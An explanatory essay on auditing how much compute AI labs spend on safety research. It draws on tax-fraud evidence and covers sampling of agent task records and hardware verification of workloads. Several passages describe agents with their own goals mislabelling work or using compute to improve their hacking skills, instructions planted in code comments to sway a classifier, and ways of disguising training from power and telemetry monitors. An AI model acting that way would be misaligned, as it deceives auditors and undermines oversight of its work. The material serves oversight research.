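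The first results were much worse than HMRC had expected. Its estimate of relief lost to error and fraud in 2020–21 rose from £336 million to £1.13 billion, according to the Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023). The estimated rate in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies rose from 5.5 to 24.4 percent, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023). The estimates rose because HMRC had checked a fair sample of claims for the first time, not because companies had changed what they claimed.

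The rate has since fallen:

| Tax year | Error and fraud as a share of relief | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21, after random enquiries | 16.7% | £1.13 billion |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | £1.34 billion |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | £759 million |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | £493 million |
| 2024–25 and 2025–26 | about 5.3% each year | Projection |

The 2020–21 rate comes from the economics blog haskelecon (2026), the next two rows from Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025), and the latest figures from *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26* by the advisory firm Azets.

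HMRC attributes the improvement to stricter rules. Since August 2023, companies have had to submit an additional form with details of their projects (Challinor 2025, *HMRC Annual Report 2024-25*). Some must also notify HMRC in advance that they plan to claim. Regfollower reports that HMRC more than doubled its compliance staff for R&D claims in three years. A change in who claims could explain some of the fall, because spending on the small-company scheme also dropped. The mix of schemes can't explain all of it, because the rate within that scheme fell from 24.4 percent in 2020–21 to 11.1 percent in 2023–24. Some companies with weak claims presumably stopped claiming, and some with good claims may have stopped too.

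About half of the claims in the first sample broke some rule, but HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than a tenth of them, so most of the errors were probably not lies. Claims that companies prepared with a specialist adviser were slightly more likely to break the rules, according to notltd's *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud*.

Frontier labs resemble the large businesses that HMRC left out of its random checks because it thought its regular contact with them already gave it enough insight. The 2023–24 error rate for the credit that large companies mainly used was 3.2 percent. That figure may be right, but HMRC was also fairly confident about small companies before it took a random sample. The National Audit Office, which audits the government, still qualified its opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts because of the level of error and fraud in these reliefs.

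### Relabelling near a threshold in China

The best evidence on deliberate relabelling comes from a Chinese tax break. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021) studies a programme that cut a company's tax rate on profits from 25 to 15 percent if its R&D spending passed a threshold share of its sales. From 2008 the threshold was 3 percent for large companies, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 6 percent for small ones.

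Suppose a company has sales of 300 million yuan, profits of 30 million and R&D of 7.5 million, or 2.5 percent of sales. Another 1.5 million yuan of R&D would bring it to the 3 percent threshold and save it 3 million in tax. It could spend the money on research, or it could relabel 1.5 million yuan of office costs as research.

The economists used companies' tax records to look for both real increases in research and relabelling of other costs. Far more companies reported R&D just above the thresholds than just below, which shows that they were reacting to the rule but not whether they did more research. The economists therefore looked at other administrative expenses, the costs that companies could most easily relabel as R&D. These dropped abruptly at the threshold. Using a model of how companies choose between research and relabelling, the economists estimated that 24.2 percent of reported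 R&D was relabelled.

The estimate depends on the model, and no inspector checked the companies' projects. The true figure could be higher if some companies relabelled spending in ways that didn't show up in administrative expenses. The study also found that the programme increased genuine research. In its simulations, thresholds worked better than ordinary tax credits where relabelling was common.

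If a quarter of the invented lab's reported safety research were other work relabelled as safety, its true safety share would be 4.5 percent of R&D compute instead of 6. This is only an illustration, because a Chinese manufacturer and an AI lab have different reasons to relabel and different chances of getting caught.

### What compute auditors could borrow

US courts generally make the taxpayer prove that a claim is correct. A regulator could do the same with safety compute by counting an hour as capability research unless the lab can show that it went to safety. The lab would then have a reason to write down its plans before starting work. The equivalent of a business component, which is the product or process that a research tax claim is tied to, would be a project with a name, a budget and a stated question. If a lab fixed its list of projects at the start of each quarter, it couldn't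 later group unrelated jobs into a new project and report it as safety research.

HMRC's experience is a strong reason to inspect some disclosures at random, but there are far fewer labs than companies claiming tax relief. If five labs published their compute allocation every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen propose, there would be 130 disclosures a year. Auditors could choose 13 at random and examine them thoroughly. This would give only a rough estimate of the error rate, but no lab would know in advance which of its disclosures would be fully inspected.

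Tax penalties would be a weaker model. In the shipbuilder's case, the IRS sought a penalty of $64,910 on unpaid tax of $324,529, or 20 percent. Ignoring interest, legal costs and the heavier penalties for fraud, a company that repays what it wrongly claimed plus 20 percent still comes out ahead on average unless its chance of getting caught is above 83 percent. Both Siemer and the Georges avoided penalties because they had relied on professional advisers in good faith, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Case* (2019) and Parker Tax Publishing's *Poultry Processor Scores Partial Win on Research Credits in Tax Court* (2026). If the same defence applied to compute, a lab could avoid penalties by hiring a consultancy to classify its jobs. A regulator could instead make the lab's own executives responsible for the classification.

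Tax disputes are also slow. The chicken producer ran its trials between 2012 and 2014, and the court ruled on them in February 2026. A regulator that took even a tenth as long to settle a disputed safety share would often be ruling on models the lab had already replaced.

### Both categories are research

The biggest difference is that a tax inspector checks whether work is research at all, rather than what kind of research it is. Nearly a third of the claims in one HMRC sample failed completely because no qualifying research had taken place. At an AI lab, capability research would pass the four-part American test as easily as safety research. An alignment researcher and a product manager might both want the same honesty training run, and it would pass whoever asked for it, because it addresses a real uncertainty, relies on computer science, improves a product and consists of experiments.

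Tax inspectors also never have to divide the cost of a study that makes a product both safer and more capable, because the company can claim all of it. A compute auditor has to decide how much of such a study counts toward safety, and tax cases offer no guidance on that.

HMRC's 5 or 6 percent would be too optimistic as an estimate of the error in a safety share, because a compute audit would start with the cases that depend on judgment. Stricter rules mostly remove claims that are plainly wrong. ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) points out that the remaining cases depend more on judgment, and that further reductions in error may be harder to achieve.

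A regulator could still adapt the American conditions. A job might count as safety research only if it addressed a specific harm, there was real doubt about how to reduce that harm, and the team had decided in advance what result would show that the method had failed. These conditions would exclude a product experiment renamed afterwards, but the honesty run could still meet them.

### Would a safety floor invite relabelling?

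A minimum safety share would work much like the Chinese threshold, since a small difference in share could decide whether a lab complied. Suppose the invented lab had to raise safety research from 6 to 10 percent of R&D compute. It would need another 17.3 million hours a month, which would cost about $25 million at $1.44 an hour. It could take those hours from capability research, or relabel 29 percent of its mixed work as safety research and change nothing else.

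Labs could be more tempted to mislabel compute than companies are to mislabel spending for a tax credit. A company that mislabels a dollar of spending under the American credit gains at most 20 cents, while a lab that mislabels a dollar of compute to meet a safety floor keeps up to a dollar's worth for capability research. If auditors caught half of such cases and made the lab supply the missing hours later, the fine would have to be about $25 million for each month of cheating to make it unprofitable, which is 25 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. A smaller fine might be enough for a lab that values safety research for its own sake, because it would gain less from relabelling.

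There are too few labs for a regulator to look for a cluster just above the 10 percent floor, as the economists did in China. A cluster wouldn't prove much anyway, because an honest lab that did only the safety research the law required would also report 10 percent. The regulator would learn more by checking which uses of compute shrank when the floor took effect. At an honest lab, capability research or some other use should fall by about 17 million hours, and the safety teams should start new jobs. At a lab that relabelled existing work, mixed work would fall by that amount while the same people ran the same code under new project names.

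## Sampling the task records of AI research agents

Siemer, the flour miller, lost its tax credits because it couldn't show how its tests were connected. AI research agents leave better evidence because they work by exchanging text with the people who instruct them and the software they use, and a lab can store all of that text. An auditor can therefore read a random sample of the agents' work, which is impossible with a human researcher's thoughts.

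### What an agent leaves behind

Suppose a researcher at the invented lab asks an agent to find out why a model has started to exaggerate its test results. The agent searches old experiments, edits a grading script, launches 12 short training runs and writes a summary. The record of this task contains:

- the prompt, which is the researcher's request in the researcher's own words
- the transcript, with every command the agent gave and every reply it got
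- the changes to the grading script, line by line
- the 12 jobs, with their settings, datasets and chip-hours
- the summary

An auditor can compare the parts of a task record. If the request was about exaggeration but the 12 runs differed only in training speed, the task was probably capability research.

Nobody could read all the task records of AI research agents. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform alone, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Its monitoring software analysed more than 1 billion of their decisions that month, or about 45 an hour for each agent. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that interactive agents worked 6 hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week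 to read everything their agents produced.

Anthropic's staff already read some transcripts. Software flags roughly 100,000 a week, and people look at about 50 of the most serious. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calculate that those 50 are about 0.0001 percent of agent activity or less. Choosing the worst cases makes sense for catching dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't show what share of the work was safety research. Fifty transcripts drawn at random would be more useful for that.

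### How Anthropic rated its own work

In September Anthropic published a prototype of an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's research Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list of more than sixty tasks in AI research modelled on O\*NET, the standard database of what American jobs involve. The scale runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task while a person makes the decisions and assembles the result. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

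Anthropic had its own models rate its internal work records, including Slack messages, on the scale. In August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above. No measured area reached level 5.

The 26 percent is a share of work, and the work that Claude led may have used more or less compute per unit of work than the rest. If it used half as much per unit, it would account for 15 percent of R&D compute, and if it used twice as much, 41 percent. Anthropic's two safety percentages imply that AI-led work took at most about half of R&D compute in mid-July. If August was similar, AI-led work used at most about 2.8 times as much compute per unit as other work.

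Anthropic believes that any frontier developer could reproduce the index with its own data and a third party's validation, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The closest thing to an outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it examines how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous contributions, Infobae reports. That is consistent with the index, which puts most work at level 3 and none at level 5, but interviews could not establish whether Claude leads 26 percent of the work rather than 15 or 40 percent.

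Interviews and surveys are a weak substitute for records. When Anthropic argued in February that its model could not easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, one of the 16 never directly answered the main question.

Ratings from different labs are also hard to compare. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, the model's core contributors rate AI's role on a five-level scale. At level 3, AI manages routine work and people approve consequential decisions, which is close to "leads" on Epoch's scale. The contributors put experimentation and deployment at level 4, and the design of architectures and learning algorithms at level 2. Pistillo and colleagues want a task force at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards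 for Super Intelligence, a US government body, to write a common reporting standard.

### Drawing tasks in proportion to compute

To estimate the safety share, an auditor first needs a list of every R&D task in the period with its chip-hours, and has to check it against the installed chips to confirm that it is complete. A task should include everything that followed from one request, such as the agent's own inference, any helper agents and the experiments they launched. Agent hours would be a poor measure of a task's size, because Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person, according to an Anthropic figure that Pistillo and colleagues cite.

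Suppose the invented lab ran 100,000 R&D tasks in June, and 1,000 of them used three quarters of the 432 million hours. If every task had the same chance of selection, a sample of 300 would include only about three of the large ones, and the auditor would have to judge most of the lab's compute from those three. The auditor should instead make each task's chance of selection proportional to its compute. One way is to imagine the tasks laid end to end on a line 432 million hours long, pick 300 random points on the line, and examine the task at each point. About 225 of the points will fall on the large tasks. The proportion of points that fall on safety research is an estimate of safety's share of compute.

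The auditor should examine every task above some size, such as 1.4 million hours, and use the random draw for the rest. Otherwise, a training run of 35 million hours would come up about 24 times in 300 draws, and one wrong decision about it would move the estimate by 8 percentage points.

The lab has to hand over its task list before the auditor picks the sample, or it could relabel the tasks the auditor picked. The auditor should choose the sample at random. Anthropic tested its models' research judgment on 129 moments in real projects, and the models' proposed next step beat the human's 64 percent of the time. But Tom's Hardware points out that the company had picked moments when the human's choice left room for improvement. It isn't possible to calculate a margin of error for a hand-picked sample like this, whereas a random sample of 129 would have had one of about 8 percentage points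 either way.

The people who classify the tasks should work blind. Somebody first removes the lab's label and the team's name from each record, and mixes tasks that the lab calls safety with tasks that it doesn't. The classifiers then apply whatever rule the lab and the regulator have agreed on for judging a task's purpose.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Whether the classifier is a person or a model, it will get some tasks wrong. Its sensitivity is the fraction of real safety tasks that it labels as safety. Its specificity is the fraction of all other tasks that it correctly labels as something else. The share of tasks that get the safety label is therefore

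observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the auditor draws 300 tasks and the classifier labels 24 of them, or 8 percent, as safety. If the classifier's sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.97, the corrected estimate of the safety share is (0.08 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.77, or 6.5 percent. About 8 of the 24 labels are probably wrong, and the classifier has probably missed about 4 real safety tasks.

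The auditor should publish a range as well as the estimate. The usual choice is a 95 percent interval, which would contain the true share in about 95 of every 100 audits done the same way. Its half-width here is

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 300) ÷ 0.77 = 0.04

so the interval runs from about 2.5 to 10.5 percent. The invented lab could not defend a claim of 20 percent against that result, but nobody could tell whether its true share was 4 percent or 6.

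A sample of 300 tasks gives almost the same precision whether the lab ran 100,000 tasks or 100 million. But halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks, so an interval of one percentage point either way takes about 4,800. If each task took an hour to read, checking a lab that published its allocation every two weeks would take 60 full-time auditors.

The classifier's error rates are also uncertain, because the auditor has to estimate them by testing it on tasks whose right answer is already known. If the test used 200 capability tasks and 50 safety tasks, this uncertainty would widen the interval for the 300-task sample to roughly 1.5 to 11.5 percent. With a 4,800-task sample, the interval would still extend about 3 points either way, so the auditor would do better to spend some of the hours that sample requires on a larger test.

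Specificity affects the estimate most, because capability tasks are much more common. With the same 24 labels, the estimated share would be 8.9 percent if specificity were 0.99 instead of 0.97, and 4.0 percent if it were 0.95. Raising sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.90 would lower the estimate only from 6.5 to 5.7 percent.

### Thirty published projects

A regulator concerned only that a lab overstates its safety work can get a much more precise estimate for the same effort by drawing all 300 tasks from the 25.9 million hours that the lab calls safety research. If the auditors reject 10 percent of those tasks, the estimated safety share falls from 6 to 5.4 percent of R&D compute, with a sampling error of about 0.2 points either way, plus any mistakes the auditors make. The sample would miss safety research that the lab filed under another heading, but a lab that wants a high share has no reason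 to do that.

Dean and Larsen suggest a similar check on a smaller scale, asking labs to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly drawn non-capabilities projects. If readers check all 30 and find no wrong labels, they can be 95 percent confident that no more than 9.5 percent of the compute in that category is mislabelled. If 9.5 percent were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would contain no wrong labels only about 5 percent of the time (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05).

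That is quite a strong result for 30 short descriptions. In Dean and Larsen's example of a lab with a limit on capability research, non-capabilities R&D takes 11 percent of all compute, so at most about 1 percent of all compute would be capability research under a false label. That would put the lab over its 20 percent limit by at most about a twentieth of the limit. At the invented lab, the true safety share would be at least 5.4 percent of R&D compute.

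All this assumes that readers recognise a wrong label when they see one. If they would spot only half of the mislabelled projects from a short description, the limit doubles:

| Projects drawn, none found mislabelled | Most that could be mislabelled, if readers spot every case | If readers spot half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

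A lab that published 30 projects every two weeks would reach 150 in ten weeks, but the figures in that row apply only if its behaviour stayed the same. A lab could label its projects correctly for ten weeks and start mislabelling them in the eleventh. Even one or two mislabelled projects would also raise the estimates considerably. With two wrong labels among 30, the best estimate is that 6.7 percent of the compute is mislabelled, but the true figure could be as high as 19.5 percent.

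Projects are also a coarse unit for measuring agent labor. An interpretability project might include 10,000 agent tasks, and a few hundred of them might make training cheaper without appearing in a one-paragraph description. An auditor could draw ten tasks at random from each published project and check them against the description. For 30 projects, this gives 300 tasks, but they would provide less information than 300 drawn independently, because tasks from the same project tend to resemble each other.

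### Tasks without a transcript

Dean and Larsen's log would keep transcripts of internal inference unless the lab has promised to delete the data. If a lab made that kind of promise to one of its own research teams, it would have a record of the chip-hours the team's agents used but no transcripts. Suppose 15 of the 300 sampled tasks have no transcript. If the classifier labels 24 of the other 285 as safety, the observed safety share could be anywhere from 8 to 13 percent, and the corrected estimate anywhere from 6.5 to 13 percent. The 15 missing transcripts add almost as much uncertainty as the sampling does.

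An auditor can reasonably leave tasks without transcripts out of the calculation only if the transcripts went missing by accident. Otherwise, the auditor can put the burden of proof on the lab, as tax courts put it on the taxpayer, and count those tasks as capability research.

An index based on chat messages and documents can miss work that people do offline. If a researcher works out an idea on a whiteboard and asks an agent to test it, the request may be the only record of the researcher's work, which makes the agent's share look larger than it was.

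### Records that the agents wrote

Agents write much of the evidence about themselves, including summaries, notes on code changes and project documents. Wilmers and colleagues describe agents taking part in Slack chats at Anthropic, so some of the messages used for the automation index may be Claude's own account of its work.

An agent's summary can be wrong because the agent misunderstood the task, but Pistillo and colleagues worry more about agents with goals of their own. They argue that such an agent, if it could choose experiments, might approve safety experiments that waste resources or use compute to improve its hacking skills. The ledger would then contain a false label even though no employee had lied. Asking the responsible researcher might not help, because people who let agents choose goals may no longer know why a job ran. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every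 experiment, and the only meaningful human role was to set the direction.

Auditors can give more weight to the parts of a record that come from systems other than the agent, such as job settings, chip-hours and the datasets a job opened. One classifier could read only these parts and another only the agent's description, and a person could then read the tasks on which they disagreed. This would catch a training run that an agent had described as a test, but it would miss a capability dataset that an agent had built and given an innocent name, unless somebody opened the data. A transcript can also contain text addressed to the classifier, such as an instruction in a code comment to treat the task as safety research. Auditors would have to search for such text before a model read the records.

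### When Claude grades Claude

Anthropic concedes that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk, Business Today reports. A model might overrate work in its own style, or fail to notice how much a person had corrected. The rater also has to decide from chat messages whether a person made the decisions or only approved them, which is a fine distinction. Epoch AI calls its ratings on the scale "quite subjective", and its researchers rated general kinds of task, not thousands of individual ones.

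The published figures limit how often the rater could have wrongly placed lesser tasks at level 4. In February the index put less than 1 percent of the work at that level. A rater that misplaced 5 percent of lesser tasks there would have reported about 5 percent even if Claude had led nothing, so the rate of such errors must have been below 1 percent. If it was still that low in August, Claude led at least 25 percent of the work, and more if the rater also overlooked some. The argument fails if Anthropic used a different model or different instructions for the rating in August. It is also weaker if August had many more borderline tasks, which a rater is most likely to get wrong.

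The same argument can't be made for the safety share, because Anthropic has published it for only one week. The correction formula would work with Claude as the classifier if people or another developer's models supplied the right answers for the test. If Claude supplied them too, they would contain the same mistakes as its classifications, and it would seem almost perfect. A second developer's model would probably make some of the same mistakes as Claude, since both learned from much of the same text, so people would still have to classify part of the sample.

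Labs also have reason to use more than one family of models for the rating. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, so a lab can't be sure that the model rating its safety research is doing so as accurately as it can.

### Staff and customer privacy

A random sample of agent records will include material unrelated to compute, such as a complaint about a manager in a chat thread that an agent read. Auditors can remove names, which blind classification requires anyway, but the person who ran an unusual experiment may be easy to identify from the work. If staff expect outsiders to read their requests, they may write them more carefully, which would make the requests worse evidence.

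Customers' conversations can enter research records when a lab trains on them or uses them to test a safeguard. The auditor usually needs to know only which dataset a job opened, not its contents.

Labs have already studied large numbers of transcripts without letting people read them individually. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a privacy-preserving method to analyse about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and reports what kinds of task people did and how often they succeeded. Epoch AI suggests classifying a lab's internal usage logs in a similar way, into categories such as writing experiment code or deciding which experiment to run next.

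An auditor who sees only totals can't tell whether the model sorted any particular task correctly. As a compromise, a model could classify the whole sample and auditors could open a small random part of it on the lab's own machines. If they opened 30 of the 300 tasks and found no errors, the model could still be wrong about as many as 9.5 percent of the 300, by the same arithmetic as for the 30 projects. Because the share being estimated is only about 6 percent, the auditors would need to open many more.

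## Checking with cloud, hardware and cryptographic evidence

The task records that an auditor samples come from the lab's own systems, so a dishonest lab could alter them first. A cloud company's bills, readings from the auditor's own meter and signatures that a chip produces itself are harder to falsify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, splits the work as Lifland does, into checking declared compute and looking for undeclared compute. Like most papers on the subject, it is about treaties between rival countries. A national regulator has an easier job, because it can also demand documents and fine a company that refuses.

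### What a cloud company can see

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so their cloud companies already hold useful evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, describes this evidence. Bills show which machines a customer had and for how long, and are very difficult for the customer to falsify. Maintenance systems record power use and traffic between machines, and some cloud companies also record how busy each chip is. Cloud companies do not normally look at a customer's code or data.

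These records are often enough to guess what kind of computation is running. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with heavy traffic between them and little to the internet. Serving customers sends a constant stream of answers out over the internet. Heim and colleagues suggest that the cloud company ask customers to declare their large jobs, test the declarations with an automatic classifier, and investigate when the classifier is unsure.

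The accuracy figures available in 2024 came from fairly artificial tests. Classifiers told AI workloads apart with 95 percent accuracy on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, but researchers had mostly run the labelled jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' jobs vary more. Heim and colleagues also doubt that a 5 percent error rate is low enough if a mistake can mean a false report to a regulator. At that rate, a cloud company that checked 2,000 large jobs a year would misjudge 100 of them.

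In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a classifier that uses telemetry, the readings of power, temperature and activity that a chip reports about itself. Their data included 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference workloads and 19 unrelated to AI. The classifier reached about 98 percent accuracy across nine types of chip. Detection fell to 43 percent against the hardest disguise, diluted low-rank adaptation, in which the operator trains only a small add-on to a model and hides the brief updates among ordinary inference.

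Cloud companies are not always independent of the labs they would report on. Google rents chips to Anthropic and also competes with it. Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI run mostly on chips that their parent companies own, so a report from the chips' owner would be another internal record.

Knowing whether a workload is training or inference also gives an auditor little evidence of whether it serves safety or capabilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may become unreliable for regulation as training and inference converge.

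### Reading the power supply

Software under the operator's control reports telemetry, so the operator could invent readings or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping their own probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models excluded from its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power draw at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's weights.

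They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise with a classifier that had seen only the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent of the diluted low-rank adaptation, depending on the model. Adding a test for the dip in power raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a lab using them would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to train at the same speed.

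Kimpson's monitor learns only from recordings of permitted work and raises an alarm at anything unlike them, including non-AI programs and a training run that threw away every update. An alarm therefore shows only that the work was undeclared, and a person has to find out what ran. The monitor can also miss training if the recordings are contaminated. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm's threshold was enough to hide one disguised run completely.

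Both probes monitored a single H200, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, far fewer than a frontier model. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a detector on simulated power traces for a whole building. The detector found training hidden among declared inference, but nobody has yet shown this with a real data centre's meter.

### Snapshots of a model in training

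Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for inspectors to match training to the developer's own records. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file gives a different hash. The scheme has four steps:

1. A chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, occasionally logs a snapshot of the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory.
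2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and ask the developer for the transcript that matches each snapshot.
4. The two sides check, by repeating parts of the training securely, that the transcript really leads to those weights.

Random inspection makes a large run hard to hide. If 10,000 of the invented lab's million chips had worked on a hidden run, a random sample of 300 chips would have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. This assumes that every chip logged a snapshot during the run.

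Inspectors could learn how much compute a run used, what kind of data went into it, what share of its steps were reinforcement learning, and how well the finished model did on tests. Shavit does not expect them to be able to tell a run's purpose from outside, since training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime. The scheme is also meant for large runs, so it would miss small alignment experiments, and it does not cover the inference that runs research agents.

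Shavit's design left problems unsolved, and researchers are still working on its parts. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a training record that a verifier can check using hashing steps that take little compute, even if the trainer and the program that produces the record collude to forge it. The verifier still needs the model's full state at the start of training.

### Signed evidence from inside the chip

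Many recent processors, including Nvidia's H100, have a trusted execution environment, a protected mode that prevents the machine's owner from reading or changing a program while it runs. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed message that contains the hash of the program it loaded. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored inside it, so a verifier can check that the message came from genuine hardware.

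An attestation can show that a particular program ran with a particular model while keeping both secret. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a developer and an evaluator who agree on test code and run it on the developer's private model and the evaluator's private questions. Each learns only the final score.

The hash has to cover everything that determines what the program does. If a lab attests only a general training program that reads its data and goals from a separate file, the hash will be identical for an alignment run and a capability run, and the signature will be valid for both.

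Many chips already have these features, but the services built on them mostly do not use them for AI models. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates attested inference as near-term and estimates that companies could meet a legal requirement for it within two or three years by adapting existing infrastructure. Neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers attested inference to customers who use models through them, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any such feature.

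### Re-running a random part of the work

A verifier can also repeat some of the computation and compare results. As with the task list, the lab has to commit first, here by handing over hashes of all its records. The verifier then chooses what to repeat.

Repeating inference exactly is difficult because chips round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order gives slightly different results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier can reproduce outputs exactly on Nvidia hardware without slowing the lab down. The lab has to avoid one class of operations and record details such as how many requests a chip processed together. The verifier needs either the same hardware or software that imitates its rounding. Because the rounding depends on the set-up, an exact match is also evidence of which software the lab used and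 how it divided the work among chips.

Training is harder to check by recomputation, because the software that speeds it up also makes it hard to repeat exactly. Earlier schemes therefore allowed some difference between the recorded weights and the recomputed ones, but *OVIG* (2026) points out that a generous allowance leaves room for cheating. Its method compares gradients, the corrections that training calculates at each step, and sets a limit based on how much they vary between machines when the training is run honestly. *ReplayAudit* (2026) seals a record of every step and re-runs randomly chosen intervals. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) has the lab commit to the values that pass between blocks of a model's layers, so that a client can later pick a block and have it recomputed in a trusted execution environment.

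These training checks are mostly for customers who pay another company to train a model and want to confirm that it did the work. An auditor could use them to check whether a declared alignment run took place. They would also help find undeclared work. Kimpson reports that estimates of hidden compute from power draw become much tighter once a verifier can re-run the declared jobs, presumably because the verifier then knows how much power those jobs need.

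### Taps and speed limits on the network

A data centre has an internal network that links its chips and an external one that carries requests in and answers out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting a device on every external link to hash all the traffic. Only the hashes leave the building, and the lab keeps the original data. If a verifier asks about a particular answer, the lab has to produce text that matches the hash and show how its models generated it.

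This could give an auditor a sealed count of customer traffic. But a lab's staff usually work outside the data centre too, so an agent's report to a researcher crosses the same links as a customer's answer. To separate the two, the auditor would have to match the traffic to account records. The lab would also have to store all the hashed data for as long as it might need to prove compliance. Traffic on any link without a device would go uncounted.

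Limiting how fast some chips can exchange data could keep them from being used for training. Chips that train a model together have to exchange corrections to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per correction, each exchange is a trillion bytes. A link limited to 10 million bytes a second would take about 28 hours to send that much, but could send a long text answer in a fraction of a second. The limit is weaker in practice, because researchers have developed training methods that exchange small, compressed updates only occasionally. It would also hinder models that produce video.

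Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), consider letting data flow in only one direction between chips that hold different layers of a model. They expect this to require custom equipment and cannot say how easily an operator could fool it. This restriction would also stop safety researchers from training models, so it would suit only chips that a lab had set aside for serving customers.

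Engineers have yet to show that taps work at full scale. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya asks whether an optical signal is still strong enough to use after it is split and whether manufacturers could make enough devices in time, and calls for pilots that begin with inference-only equipment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines taps with random re-runs on machines that have no outside connection. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum post about the same design, invites readers to attack the design on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory.

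### Mechanisms built into the hardware

Hardware-enabled mechanisms put the check on the chip or next to it. A simple one might be a power or bandwidth meter that signs its readings and detects tampering. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, such a meter cannot attest to anything about the computation inside the chip. More ambitious designs would sit in the path of the code and data, where they could in principle confirm any property of a computation or block the computation.

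A family of designs called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) might make it possible to prove that a chip had *not* trained a model, by accounting for all the operations the chip performed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the framework as still in an early design stage. Among experts consulted for the UN brief, the most optimistic expected that hardware good enough for rival states would need tens of millions of dollars and two years to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

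In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that countries cannot yet verify rules about computation in data centres but probably could after a few years of serious effort. One of their schemes needs purpose-built verification hardware in each data centre, plus a separate data centre, checked by all sides, to analyse the results.

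| Method | What a verifier learns | Main cost | State in 2026 | Evidence of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud classification | Chips, hours and probable kind of job | Low, since most of the data exists | Feasible for large jobs, weaker against disguise | None |
| Power probes | Whether a chip trained, or departed from its declaration | Physical access to each chip | Tests on single chips | None |
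| Weight snapshots | Which training run a chip worked on | New firmware and stored transcripts | Design | Only through the declared code and data |
| Attestation | Which program and model ran | Rebuilt software for running models | In many chips, absent from major AI services | Only through the declared code and data |
| Re-running | Whether declared work took place, and its size | Detailed records and a little compute | Exact for some inference, approximate for training | Only through the declared code and data |
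| Network taps | What entered and left a data centre | A device on every link, and storage | Designs that need pilots | Can help identify customer traffic |
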